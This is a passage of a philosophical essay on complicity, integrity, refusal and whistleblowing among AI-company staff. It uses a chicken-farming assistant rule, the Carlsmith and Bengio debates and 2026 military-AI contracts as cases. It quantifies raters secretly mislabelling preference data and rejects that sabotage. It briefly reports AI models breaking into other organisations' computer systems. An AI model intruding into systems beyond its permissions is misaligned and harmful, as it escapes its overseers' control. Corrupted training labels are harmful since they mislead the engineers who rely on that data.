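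Williams used the word "commitments" for some of the aims people can build their lives around, such as those involving a person, a cause or an institution. A utilitarian has to treat a commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever, given other people's aims, doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of anyone, because people's actions would no longer come from their own convictions. He called the demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on [their] integrity".

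Williams's objection was not that George would be miserable in the laboratory. A utilitarian can add that misery to the sum, where it usually won't weigh much. Williams even argued that a strict utilitarian should ignore it, because by utilitarian standards George would be feeling bad about having done the right thing. But George can't see the feeling as mere discomfort, because it expresses his belief that the work is wrong. An employer who offered the rater a day off to recover from the shed plans would make a similar mistake by treating the rater's moral objection as discomfort.

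### Why Jim should probably shoot

Williams gave no formula for telling the two cases apart. He suggested asking how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed. If Jim mainly objects to people being killed, shooting one captive to save nineteen serves his commitment better than refusing. Williams also asked how much it matters that the people at risk are actually there, since George's possible victims are hypothetical and far away. The cases also differ in how much each man would give up and what he would achieve. Jim would do one terrible thing and nineteen people would live, while George would work at the laboratory for years to slow the research a little.

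Staff therefore can't cite Williams as a general justification for refusing. The policy writer can also usefully ask his question about killing of her own case, and consider whether she objects to chickens suffering or to contributing to it. If she objects mainly to the suffering, and her drafting keeps the part of the rule that lets the assistant discuss it, then drafting the rule carries out her commitment. The rater can't make the same argument because the rater has no such influence over the rule.

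The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* reviews several replies to Williams. Some critics point out that if George were a convinced utilitarian, he could take the job without acting against his convictions. That may rescue the theory, but it doesn't help a George who isn't a utilitarian. Elizabeth Ashford's more troubling reply is that morality may be that demanding, and that integrity should be hard to keep in a world full of preventable suffering. Williams comes close to conceding this about Jim, so part of the disagreement is over how much must be at stake before someone should act against their convictions.

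People can also build their lives around something bad. Webber (2023) objects that anyone who acts on their deepest motives has integrity in Williams's sense, even if those motives are wrong and it would be better not to act on them. The deeper a commitment is, the more a person would lose by giving way, but a deep commitment can still be wrong.

### The charge of caring about clean hands

Suppose Jim refuses, says that at least no killing will come about through him, and then hears twenty shots. He seems to have cared more about his own virtue than about the captives. Williams discussed this charge of moral self-indulgence in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981).

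He agreed that it is a real fault but thought it narrower than his critics supposed. A person is self-indulgent when he thinks about his own generosity instead of what somebody needs, just as a man may do something reckless out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde. A utilitarian can also have this fault, for example if he abandons a person who depends on him, for the sake of the general good, because he likes to see himself as the kind of man who makes such choices.

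We can't tell whether a person has this fault just from hearing them say "not through me." Williams thought that these words express no motive by themselves, and that they could come from fear of contamination, something like pride, or simply hatred of the thing being done. He also denied that integrity is a motive. People show integrity by acting on what they care about most, and as they act they are thinking about that rather than about their integrity.

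It is hard to tell which motive led someone to refuse, even in one's own case. Williams gave some weight to whether the person loses something by refusing. It also seems fair to look at what she does next. If the policy writer declines the task and never asks what her colleague wrote instead, she was probably thinking mostly about herself.

This reply is a better defense of Jim's character than of his choice. He could refuse out of horror at killing, with no thought of himself, and still be wrong to refuse.

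### Staying to argue

In *Standing for Something* (1995), Cheshire Calhoun argues that Williams and others made integrity too private, a matter of a person's relation to herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Calhoun considers it a social virtue. People are trying to work out together what is worth doing, and a person with integrity stands up for her best judgement because it ought to matter to the others. She lacks integrity if she lies about her views, hides them, recants under pressure or sells them out for a reward. She must also have proper respect for other people's judgement, which fanatics lack.

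On Calhoun's account, the policy writer may show more integrity by staying than by leaving. If she resigns without giving a reason, her colleagues miss a judgement they needed to hear. If she argues against the rule, loses, and drafts it with her dissent on record, she has hidden nothing. A rater who secretly marks the wrong answers as better fails Calhoun's standard because of the concealment, however sincere the rater's concern for the birds.

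But arguing isn't always enough, because Calhoun also expects people to act on their best judgement. If the policy writer loses the argument but still thinks she ought not to draft the rule, then drafting it goes against her judgement, even if she attaches an eloquent memo objecting to it.

Weithman (1995), in a review of Calhoun's article, asks who belongs to the community of people judging together. Calhoun's examples include Galileo and Luther, whose judgements still matter centuries later, but most of us would have to be badly self-deceived to act as if ours will. The question is a practical one for the rater, because a contractor may have only a comment box to write in and nobody to address, while the policy writer has colleagues who will at least read her memo.

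Weithman also holds that standing by a false judgement isn't integrity. If so, nobody could say whether the rater or the engineer has integrity without first settling the argument about chickens. People don't use the word that way. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who strongly disagrees with the Pope about the role of women in the Church and still calls him a man of integrity. It also points out a more serious weakness in Calhoun's account, which doesn't make clear how much respect for other people's views is "proper". People we admire for their integrity have often held out against nearly everyone around them.

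### A politician's integrity

Tillyris (2017), in *Political Integrity and Dirty Hands*, goes further than Calhoun and argues that a politician's integrity can require compromise and even betrayal. Politicians depend on rivals who don't share their values and never will. If they insist on all their principles, they lose any chance of realising some of them, and so betray them all.

One of his examples is the American Tax Reform Act of 1986. The Democrats wanted to close loopholes that benefited special interests and the wealthy, and agreed to a radical cut in the top tax rate. The Republicans wanted lower rates, and accepted changes that left the wealthy paying a larger share of income tax revenue than before. There would have been no reform if each party had not given up things it believed in.

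Walzer described a decent politician who gets his hands dirty in an emergency and can clean them afterwards. Tillyris thinks this makes politics look much too innocent, because compromise and betrayal are everyday parts of the job. Tillyris may be too quick to call all such compromise betrayal. In *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands*, Hall holds that compromising on a principle need not wrong anyone, and a Democrat who voted for the lower top tax rate had arguably just made the best deal available.

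The policy writer's meetings are a little like this. If she refuses to discuss any rule that lets the assistant help with intensive farming, her colleagues will probably write one without her, and it may not mention suffering at all. But Tillyris limits his argument to politics, and part of it depends on goods such as public order and security, which politicians have to protect. He cites Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, who sided with Stalin because Hitler threatened Britain's survival. Nothing comparable depends on a rule about shed plans. So his practical point about bargaining applies to her, but his tolerance of deception hardly does. Even less of his argument applies to the rater, who has nothing to bargain with.

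### What the farming rule costs each of them

For anyone who has to carry out a decision they reject, three questions give a rough measure of the cost to their integrity:

- Is the value at stake central to the person's life? The best evidence is what they have already given up for it.
- Does the task require them to act directly against that value? It does if doing the task well is itself the thing they object to. It doesn't if they only keep the building running.
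- How often do they have to do it?

The answers show how much the work would harm the person who does it, but not whether they may do it. Jim's integrity might suffer terribly, but he should probably still shoot. Webber's objection also applies here. An engineer whose life revolves around contempt for some minority would lose a great deal by training the assistant to treat its members politely, but the company should still insist on it.

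The rater's commitment is twenty years old and affects every meal, and the task conflicts with it fairly directly. The rater could say that a label only records what the guidelines call for, but still has to mark down a warning that he or she would gladly have written. How often this happens may matter most. Two shed plans among two hundred comparisons in a day are unpleasant, but three weeks of nothing except farm plans would be much more like George's job. So the rater probably suffers the greatest loss of integrity, despite contributing least to the sheds.

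Suppose the policy writer thinks intensive farming is cruel but still eats eggs and has never arranged her life around animals. Her involvement is about as direct as it could be, because she writes the approved example herself, but she does it once and returns to it only when the company revises the rule. The work damages her integrity moderately, and less if her draft protects something she cares about. The damage would be greater if her managers liked the result and also put her in charge of the rules on fishing, fur and animal testing.

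The engineer dislikes assistants that lecture people, but few people build their lives around that dislike. Although the engineer works directly on training the model to give the long answers, these are a small part of what the engineer trains it to do. For most engineers, the harm to their integrity would be small. But this one might come from a family of chicken farmers and have spent years defending them against people who, in the engineer's view, despise them. The harm could then be close to the rater's. This view gives the two convictions equal weight, unlike the dirty hands view, because it concerns what the work does to the person doing it. If the company lets the rater skip the shed plans for the sake of integrity, it should be just as willing to let this engineer hand the long answers to a colleague.

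## Does it matter that someone else would do the work?

If the policy writer declines to draft the farming rule, the company will ask a colleague, who will probably write much the same sentence. The views described so far differ sharply on whether this excuses the policy writer for drafting it.

Lepora and Goodin hold that a person contributes less if someone else is ready to replace them. Suppose the policy writer's invented contribution score of 0.4 applies only if nobody would replace her. If there is a 95% chance that somebody would, and her contribution shrinks in proportion, her blame score falls from 2.16 to 0.11. The same calculation applies to each of her colleagues, so if a company had enough qualified writers, hardly anyone would be to blame for its rules.

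Kutz's principle avoids this result because it makes people accountable for what they take part in, regardless of the difference they make. Being replaceable doesn't restore the rater's integrity either. Someone else's willingness to mark the shed plans doesn't make the work fit the rater's own life, just as having a keener candidate for the job didn't make weapons research fit George's.

### Glover on making no difference

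In a paper first published in English in 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons (Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country didn't do this research, but correctly says that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost anything, since there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

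People often confuse the claim that their act makes no difference with the claim that it makes very little. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of beans. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, and in the English wording that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm". But the villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who adds to it has done a fraction of it, even if nobody could notice it. Each bandit has therefore taken the equivalent of one lunch.

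This is a good answer to a rater who says that one label among thousands makes no noticeable difference. But it doesn't answer a rater who says that someone else would do the work anyway. If one bandit stays at home and his cousin goes instead, the villagers still lose all their beans.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects the idea of shares, because a person's share of a group's harm doesn't show what would have happened if that person had acted differently. He thinks people are usually wrong to believe that they make no difference. In one of his examples, a supermarket orders a crate of 25 chickens each time it has sold 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering one for 25 birds, so on average each purchase leads to an order for one. Refusing to draft a rule may work similarly. Usually it will change nothing, but occasionally the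 company may find nobody else suitable and drop the rule.

Another common reply to the scientist is "What if everyone did the same?" Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, doubts that this reply works. A full description of the scientist's act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. If everyone in that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused and their replacements accepted.

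Glover thinks it is more promising to look at all the other effects of accepting or refusing. If the scientist refuses, he can look for useful research, probably harder than his rival for the job would have. His refusal may make colleagues who respect him think worse of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. If he accepts and deliberately works slowly, the habit of pretending may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also describes "spirals", in which one person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. For instance, a small political party that gains votes looks more likely to win, so it gains more.

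Glover admits that these side effects may instead favour taking the job if the scientist has little influence, a large family and no other offers. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that, on his view, an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong.

Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip a vote, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. The same teaching notes object that failing to do one's part may be unfair even if it burdens nobody. On either view, fairness can count against refusing. If the policy writer refuses and the colleague who takes over also thinks the sheds are cruel, she has only passed the unpleasant task to someone else.

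Glover doubts that someone should refuse to act merely to avoid being the one who does wrong. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we could admire his character and still think he chose wrongly. Glover suggests we would admire him less if he said he had read an article by Bernard Williams and therefore had to keep his integrity, even if nineteen more people died.

The joke is fair against Jim, because his refusal would be disastrous for the captives, but it doesn't apply to the rater. If another rater would mark the same plan as better, refusing makes no difference to the chickens. Being completely replaceable removes both the main reason to refuse and the main objection to refusing, so the rater is free to refuse for the sake of integrity.

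### When the answer changes

The policy writer may not be completely replaceable, so she could try to estimate what her refusal would change. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the approved rule would make 100,000 birds a year worse off, not counting those whose owners would have got the same plans elsewhere.

If she drafts the rule, she has a 20% chance of getting a softer version approved, in which the standard plans include more space and better ventilation. This would spare 30,000 of the birds. If she refuses, there is a 95% chance that a colleague takes over. The colleague cares less about chickens and would write a version that harms 105,000. In the other 5% of cases the company finds nobody, the assistant doesn't help with intensive farms at all, and no birds are worse off. In thousands of birds a year, the expected harm is

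if she drafts: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 100 = 94

if she refuses: 0.95 × 105 + 0.05 × 0 = 99.75

On these figures she should draft the rule. Fairly small changes to them reverse the answer, as the table shows. Harm is again measured in thousands of birds a year.

| Situation | Chance she softens the rule | Chance a colleague takes over | Harm from the colleague's version | Expected harm if she drafts | Expected harm if she refuses |
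|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 95% | 105 | 94 | 99.75 |
| Managers dictate the wording | 0% | 95% | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Fewer colleagues are willing | 20% | 80% | 105 | 94 | 84 |
| The colleague drafts badly, so the assistant often fails to follow the rule | 20% | 95% | 90 | 94 | 85.5 |

With the other starting figures unchanged, refusing becomes better once the chance that the company would replace her falls below about 90%. The threshold is this high because stopping the approved rule would spare all the birds, while softening it would spare fewer than a third. A 10% chance of stopping the rule is worth as much as a 33% chance of softening it.

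The chance of a replacement also depends on what the policy writer's colleagues decide. Suppose four of them could take over, and they decide independently. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, there is a 6% chance that all four refuse, and she does better to draft. If each has a 60% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is 13%, and she does better to refuse. So she should ask them before she says that somebody else would do it, as each of them may be saying the same about her.

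The rater would almost certainly be replaced by someone following the same guidelines, and has almost no chance of softening the rule. The expected harm is therefore about 100 whether or not the rater does the work.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree publicly about a much larger version of this choice. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic to help design the character and values of its model, Claude. He thought the technology such companies were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk on everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for avoiding it.

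He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. Designing the values of increasingly powerful AI seemed to him an unprecedented problem that his background suited him to work on. He also wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about from a distance.

Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. It added to the race between companies, but it could publish safety research on advanced models, set an example for the industry and share evidence of danger. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he pointed out that one would also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

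He believes the only viable justification for AI companies trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, is that somebody else might build it anyway, though he adds that people can badly misuse this justification. He also considers the objection that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every company to follow, and so drop out of the race. He replies that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't lead to theirs. Like Lyons, he thinks asking what would happen if everyone stopped doesn't help much when some people clearly won't.

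But Carlsmith also concedes that, to a first approximation, someone who joins an institution should expect to strengthen whatever direction it is already taking. If it does more harm than good, then by default so will they. He thinks a person's own work can do enough good to outweigh this, but that people have to judge each case separately and allow for bias. Whether working there is morally permissible is a further question, which he answers mostly by intuition. He knows people who work on AI safety inside institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

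That intuition is weak support, because it is based on people he knows whose job is to reduce the harm. It may be right about them and still not justify joining a harmful institution to do its ordinary work. The policy writer objects to the task itself, so Carlsmith's first approximation applies more directly to her. If she can't name anything she has a realistic chance of changing, she should expect her skill mainly to make the farming rule work better.

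### Bengio's letter and the people who left

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff at the leading AI companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says he isn't judging those who stay, and concedes that they have far more information and resources to bring about change than the public does. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects each company's claim that it has to win because only it would use the technology morally.

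Bengio has an interest in people accepting this advice. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says that it and similar groups are short of people. Still, a person's alternatives matter, including any useful research that Glover's scientist could do elsewhere.

Bengio's account of his own past may be more persuasive. For years, he told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find solutions in time. He now thinks this was motivated reasoning that let him continue with work he loved. His excuse was that others would repair the harm, while the scientist's was that others would do the work anyway, and both rest on a convenient guess about what other people will do.

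Several people who left AI companies in 2026 described similar reasoning among their colleagues. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. In Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

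Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says many safety researchers want to do what is right but feel their companies are trapped: if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, because he thinks companies need outside checks.

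Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explains how the argument can distort judgement. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and believes the company was founded sincerely. But if its staff think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of the rivals, because Anthropic's own speed becomes harder to defend the better they look. Zarkesh didn't recognise the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

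David Robinson mainly criticized how OpenAI worked. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that he thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Robinson concluded the pressure for safety could come only from outside the company. He is one person, but he had held a job in which an insider might expect to have influence.

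Staff could also say such things without leaving. Nolan reports that two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said while keeping their jobs.

Nate Soares doesn't claim to know whether people may build a dangerous technology because they could do it more safely than their competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything they can to change the circumstances (*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res 2026). This seems right, and it applies to smaller cases too. If the policy writer drafts the rule because a colleague otherwise would, she should at least find out whether the two of them could object together.

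### From the whole enterprise to one rule

Carlsmith, Bengio and the people who resigned disagree about whether anyone should race to build such powerful AI, and whether good people should help. That is a different question from whether someone should write a rule about chicken sheds. When human extinction is at stake, even a very small change in its probability may justify staying or leaving. The farming rule could harm a great many birds, but the company can revise it.

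The policy writer can also decline one task, say why, and, if the company tolerates this, keep her job and her place in the meetings. This option doesn't help someone who objects to the whole enterprise. Carlsmith had to join Anthropic to help design Claude's values from inside. The policy writer is already inside, so by refusing the task she gives up only the drafter's extra influence over the rule's wording. That influence may be considerable, but she would lose much more by resigning.

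It is also harder for her than for an AI company to argue that a replacement would do much worse, because her replacement is likely to be more like her. A company that stops may lose its place at the front to a rival with different leaders and aims, while a colleague who takes over from her has the same managers and instructions, and the same decision to write down.

The warnings about motivated reasoning do apply here, because she has to guess what her colleague would write. In the starting figures, the colleague's version harms 105,000 birds. If the true number is 98,000, refusing leads to an expected harm of 93,100, which is lower than the 94,000 if she drafts. An error of 7% about her colleague is enough to reverse the answer, and she may well make one if she wants to believe that nobody else in the department cares about animal welfare.

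Glover considered a more general version of this worry, the objection that if everyone decided by weighing consequences, people would rationalise doing what suited them. He replied in part that a moral view can be correct even if spreading it widely would be unwise. That may defend the theory, but it is little help to a company where everyone given an unwelcome task can make the same calculation. A better safeguard is for the policy writer to show her estimates to someone who would gain nothing from her staying and who knows the colleague she is worried about.

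### What records could show

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that companies could record. For each disputed rule, a company could keep each draft and record which staff objected, which refused, who took over, and how their version differed. A published account of staff objections, like the one OpenAI gave of the proposals from its 2025 consultation, would show how often people change a rule from inside and how often a refusal stops or delays one.

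The public evidence is about much larger decisions and is hard to interpret. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, and that the heads of leading AI companies added to this attention by calling for a slowdown. But AI models had recently broken into other organisations' computer systems, so the resignation wasn't the only possible cause of the surge.

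There is also some evidence on the other side. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, partly in response to such concerns. If so, people who stayed had some influence when they spoke together, but that doesn't tell us much about what one policy writer could do alone.

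Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next major training run and moving many researchers to safety work, but also says the company gave up an earlier commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Anthropic employed many people who cared about safety at the time. Perhaps they had little influence, or perhaps the new policy would have been weaker without them, and an outsider can't tell which.

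The public record is probably also misleading about how often each choice works. Someone who resigns may write an essay about it, while someone who persuades a manager to delete a sentence usually tells nobody outside the company. But people who stay also have a reason to exaggerate what they achieved.

Even if complete records showed that the policy writer's refusal would have changed nothing, Kutz would still hold her accountable for joining in. But the records would matter a great deal to someone who stays only because of the good she expects to do.

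She could begin by keeping her own record. Suppose she writes down before each rule that she has a 20% chance of softening it, and after ten rules she hasn't softened any. This would happen about 11% of the time if her estimate were right and about 60% of the time if her real chance were 5%, so her record is more than five times as likely under the lower figure. With a 5% chance, drafting the farming rule would still be better on the starting figures, but only by 1,250 birds a year, and her estimate of what her colleague would have written could easily be off by more than that.

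## When objection is owed and when refusal is

A policy writer with only a 5% chance of softening the farming rule has little reason to draft it for the chickens' sake. But she has other choices besides drafting it in silence and leaving the company. Roughly in order of what they usually cost her, they are:

- recorded objection, in which she drafts the rule and puts her disagreement in writing
- argument, in which she uses evidence and allies to try to change the decision
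- a request for reassignment, which her manager may turn down
- open refusal
- resignation
- public disclosure of what she knows, before or after leaving.

Whether objecting, refusing or resigning is hardest on an employee depends on her circumstances. Attacking a director's favourite project in a meeting may hurt her more than quietly asking for other work, and resigning does her little harm if three other companies want to hire her.

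The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation does can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, but if the people who care most leave early, the complaints get weaker. Hirschman had seen this on Nigeria's railways, where the customers who most minded the bad service switched to lorries and the railways were under little pressure to improve. Reassignment and open refusal avoid some of this loss, because the policy writer keeps her place in the meetings.

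Hirschman also saw how staying can go wrong. Few of the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War resigned over it. Colleagues treated some of them as official devil's advocates, which let everyone feel the doubts had been heard and made the doubters' advice easy to predict and discount. An official in that position can always tell himself that the worse the policy becomes, the more the government needs him there. The policy writer could end up the same way if she files the same memo at every revision. It would help if she decided beforehand what would make her stop drafting, and told someone.

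### When an employee must tell the public

Philosophers have written more about public disclosure than about options that require less sacrifice. Many assume that disclosure needs justifying because employees owe their employer some loyalty, though others reply that a job is only an exchange of labour for money.

Richard De George's conditions are the standard ones. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, part of a course for engineers, lists five:

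1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat and her objection to her immediate superior, and has concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. She has tried the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
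5. She has good reason to believe that going public will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

For De George, disclosure is permissible if conditions 1 to 3 hold, and a duty only if 4 and 5 hold as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* connects these extra conditions to the general rule that nobody has to make huge personal sacrifices for other people's interests. Its example is Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator. The company's lawyers pursued him and his family, costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

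Michael Davis thought that this theory didn't fit the facts. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, tests his own on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger and who testified to a presidential commission after it exploded. The crew were already dead, so his testimony could not prevent that harm. On Davis's theory an employee must reveal what she knows if:

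1. she knows it through her work for the organisation
2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she keeps quiet
5. she has good grounds for both beliefs
6. both beliefs are true.

Davis is concerned with the employee's own complicity, and De George with preventing harm. The table shows where this makes a difference, assuming that the employee has good evidence and that internal complaints have failed.

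| Situation | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Going public would probably stop a serious harm, but her own work has no part in it | Required | Not required |
| Her work contributes to a serious harm, but going public would almost certainly change nothing | Permitted | Required |
| Her work contributes to a serious wrong that does the public no great harm | Conditions for permission not met | Required |

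De George gives the better answer in the first situation, because an employee who could prevent a disaster by speaking shouldn't keep quiet just because another team is building the dangerous product. Davis's theory also has the odd result, as the encyclopedia points out, that people who had already left their company, such as the former tobacco executive Jeffrey Wigand, weren't really whistleblowers. Boisjoly is not a clear counterexample to De George, because other shuttles were going to fly and honest testimony could help protect their crews.

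Davis seems right that people feel a special duty to speak out when their own work is part of the wrong. But complicity is a better reason for refusing than for going public. If the policy writer declines to draft the rule, her work no longer contributes to it, whether or not she tells a newspaper.

Neither theory fits the farming rule well. Chickens aren't members of the public, and an impartial observer could look at all the policy writer's evidence and still disagree with her. If the company publishes its model specification, she has nothing to reveal. Disclosure matters more when a company publishes one rule and trains its model on another.

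### Why open refusal is easier to defend than bad work

Someone who secretly does the work badly can have a larger effect than someone who refuses. Of the 1,000 raters who compared two shed plans, 950 preferred the one without the welfare warning, which put the plans' scores 2.944 points apart. If 100 of the 950 openly refuse, the remaining labels are 850 to 50 and the gap falls only to 2.833. If the same 100 secretly mark the other plan as better, the labels are 850 to 150 and the gap falls to 1.735.

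This makes sabotage tempting, but it is also the main thing wrong with it. Raters who deliberately mislabel data overrule the company without giving anyone a chance to answer them or to notice if they are mistaken. They may also harm users in ways they didn't intend. A model trained on these labels might start adding warnings to other lawful requests, and engineers might miss the cause because they would be looking for an honest error. And if a rater may do this for the birds' sake, an engineer may do it for the farmers' sake, and nobody could trust the company's data.

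Open refusal also helps the objector check her own position. She loses something by refusing openly, so she has a reason to ask whether she really believes what she says, and her colleagues can tell her if she has misunderstood the task.

Some secret sabotage is still admirable. Oskar Schindler's last factory was supposed to make shells for the German army and produced almost none that worked. But Schindler could not have refused openly without getting his workers killed, and he faced a regime that nobody could argue with. An employee who could lose her job has a serious problem, but she has options other than deceiving her colleagues.

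Anonymous leaks are an intermediate case. *Don't Blow the Whistle!* argues that openly reporting wrongdoing to people in authority is usually disastrous for the whistleblower and the cause, that legal protection usually fails, and that leaking is often more promising. That may be good advice about disclosure, but sabotage is different because a saboteur hides the act itself, while a leaker hides a name but gives other people information they can check.

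### What an objector has to hand over

Doctors have long argued about what they owe patients when they refuse to provide a treatment. Many professional bodies let a doctor decline to perform an abortion, for example, but expect the doctor to help the patient find someone who will. The American Medical Association's code generally asks objecting doctors to refer patients, but lets those who also object to referring give impartial guidance on where to find treatment. Ontario's medical regulator is stricter and requires an "effective referral" to a willing and available provider. Some doctors challenged this requirement in court because they thought referring a patient made them complicit, but they lost on appeal in 2019.

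The philosopher Dan Brock (2008) called referral the "conventional compromise" and defended it against the charge of complicity. But the doctors have a point on Lepora and Goodin's definition, because a doctor who knowingly sends a patient to a colleague for an operation contributes to it, though less than the surgeon does. If the operation is wrong, that contribution counts against referring, but it may matter little compared with leaving the patient without care. Referral seems a reasonable demand when the patient is ill, has little time, and may not know what is available. It would be monstrous to demand it of a doctor who refuses to assist at a torture session.

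Unlike a patient, an AI company has managers who know who else can do the work, so an objecting engineer doesn't have to find a replacement or persuade a colleague to take over. The people most like patients are the users, and perhaps the colleagues at the next stage, who may suffer if the work stops halfway.

Suppose the engineer refuses to train the assistant to give farmers long answers about suffering, but the same batch of training examples also teaches it to warn people about ammonia in closed sheds. A replacement who didn't know this might delete the whole batch. The engineer should mention the ammonia warnings, give notice before the training run starts, and leave an honest record of what is finished and what is broken. The engineer doesn't have to make the long answers more persuasive before handing over the work. A fair test of whether the engineer must pass on information is whether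 leaving it out could hurt people whichever side is right about the disputed rule.

Handing over one's work still helps carry out the rule. An engineer who thinks the long answers it requires are mildly insulting to farmers can hardly refuse a handover on that ground. But someone asked to hand over a system for choosing whom to kill might reasonably refuse to explain anything except how to switch it off.

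### The dispute over military AI

Staff at several AI companies had to choose among these responses in 2026, over military use of their models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

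Anthropic refused to sign without two exceptions, for mass surveillance within the United States and for autonomous weapons. The government cancelled its contracts and labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal hours after the talks collapsed. OpenAI said its contract had the same limits Anthropic had wanted, but it accepted the "all lawful use" wording.

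Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document, released in September, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that turns down as few requests as possible. To meet this disputed clause, policy staff would have had to rewrite guidelines, raters to mark more refusals as failures, and engineers to train on the results.

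OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The evidence is unclear. The request for the documents asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents released was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, someone there read the clause and successfully objected to it.

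Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in early March, long before anyone outside knew of the clause. She accepted that AI matters for national security, but thought OpenAI had moved too fast on two limits: no spying on Americans unless a court supervises it, and no weapons that kill unless a person approves. These, she wrote, "deserved more deliberation than they got". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* quotes a further statement in which she called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost", because the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails.

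So she objected mainly to how OpenAI had decided, and her work was only distantly related to the contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that she handled hardware and operations within the robotics division and was neither a researcher nor the head of robotics. The agreement was about making OpenAI's models available on the Pentagon's secure systems. On Lepora and Goodin's account she contributed little to it, and on Davis's she probably had no duty to disclose anything.

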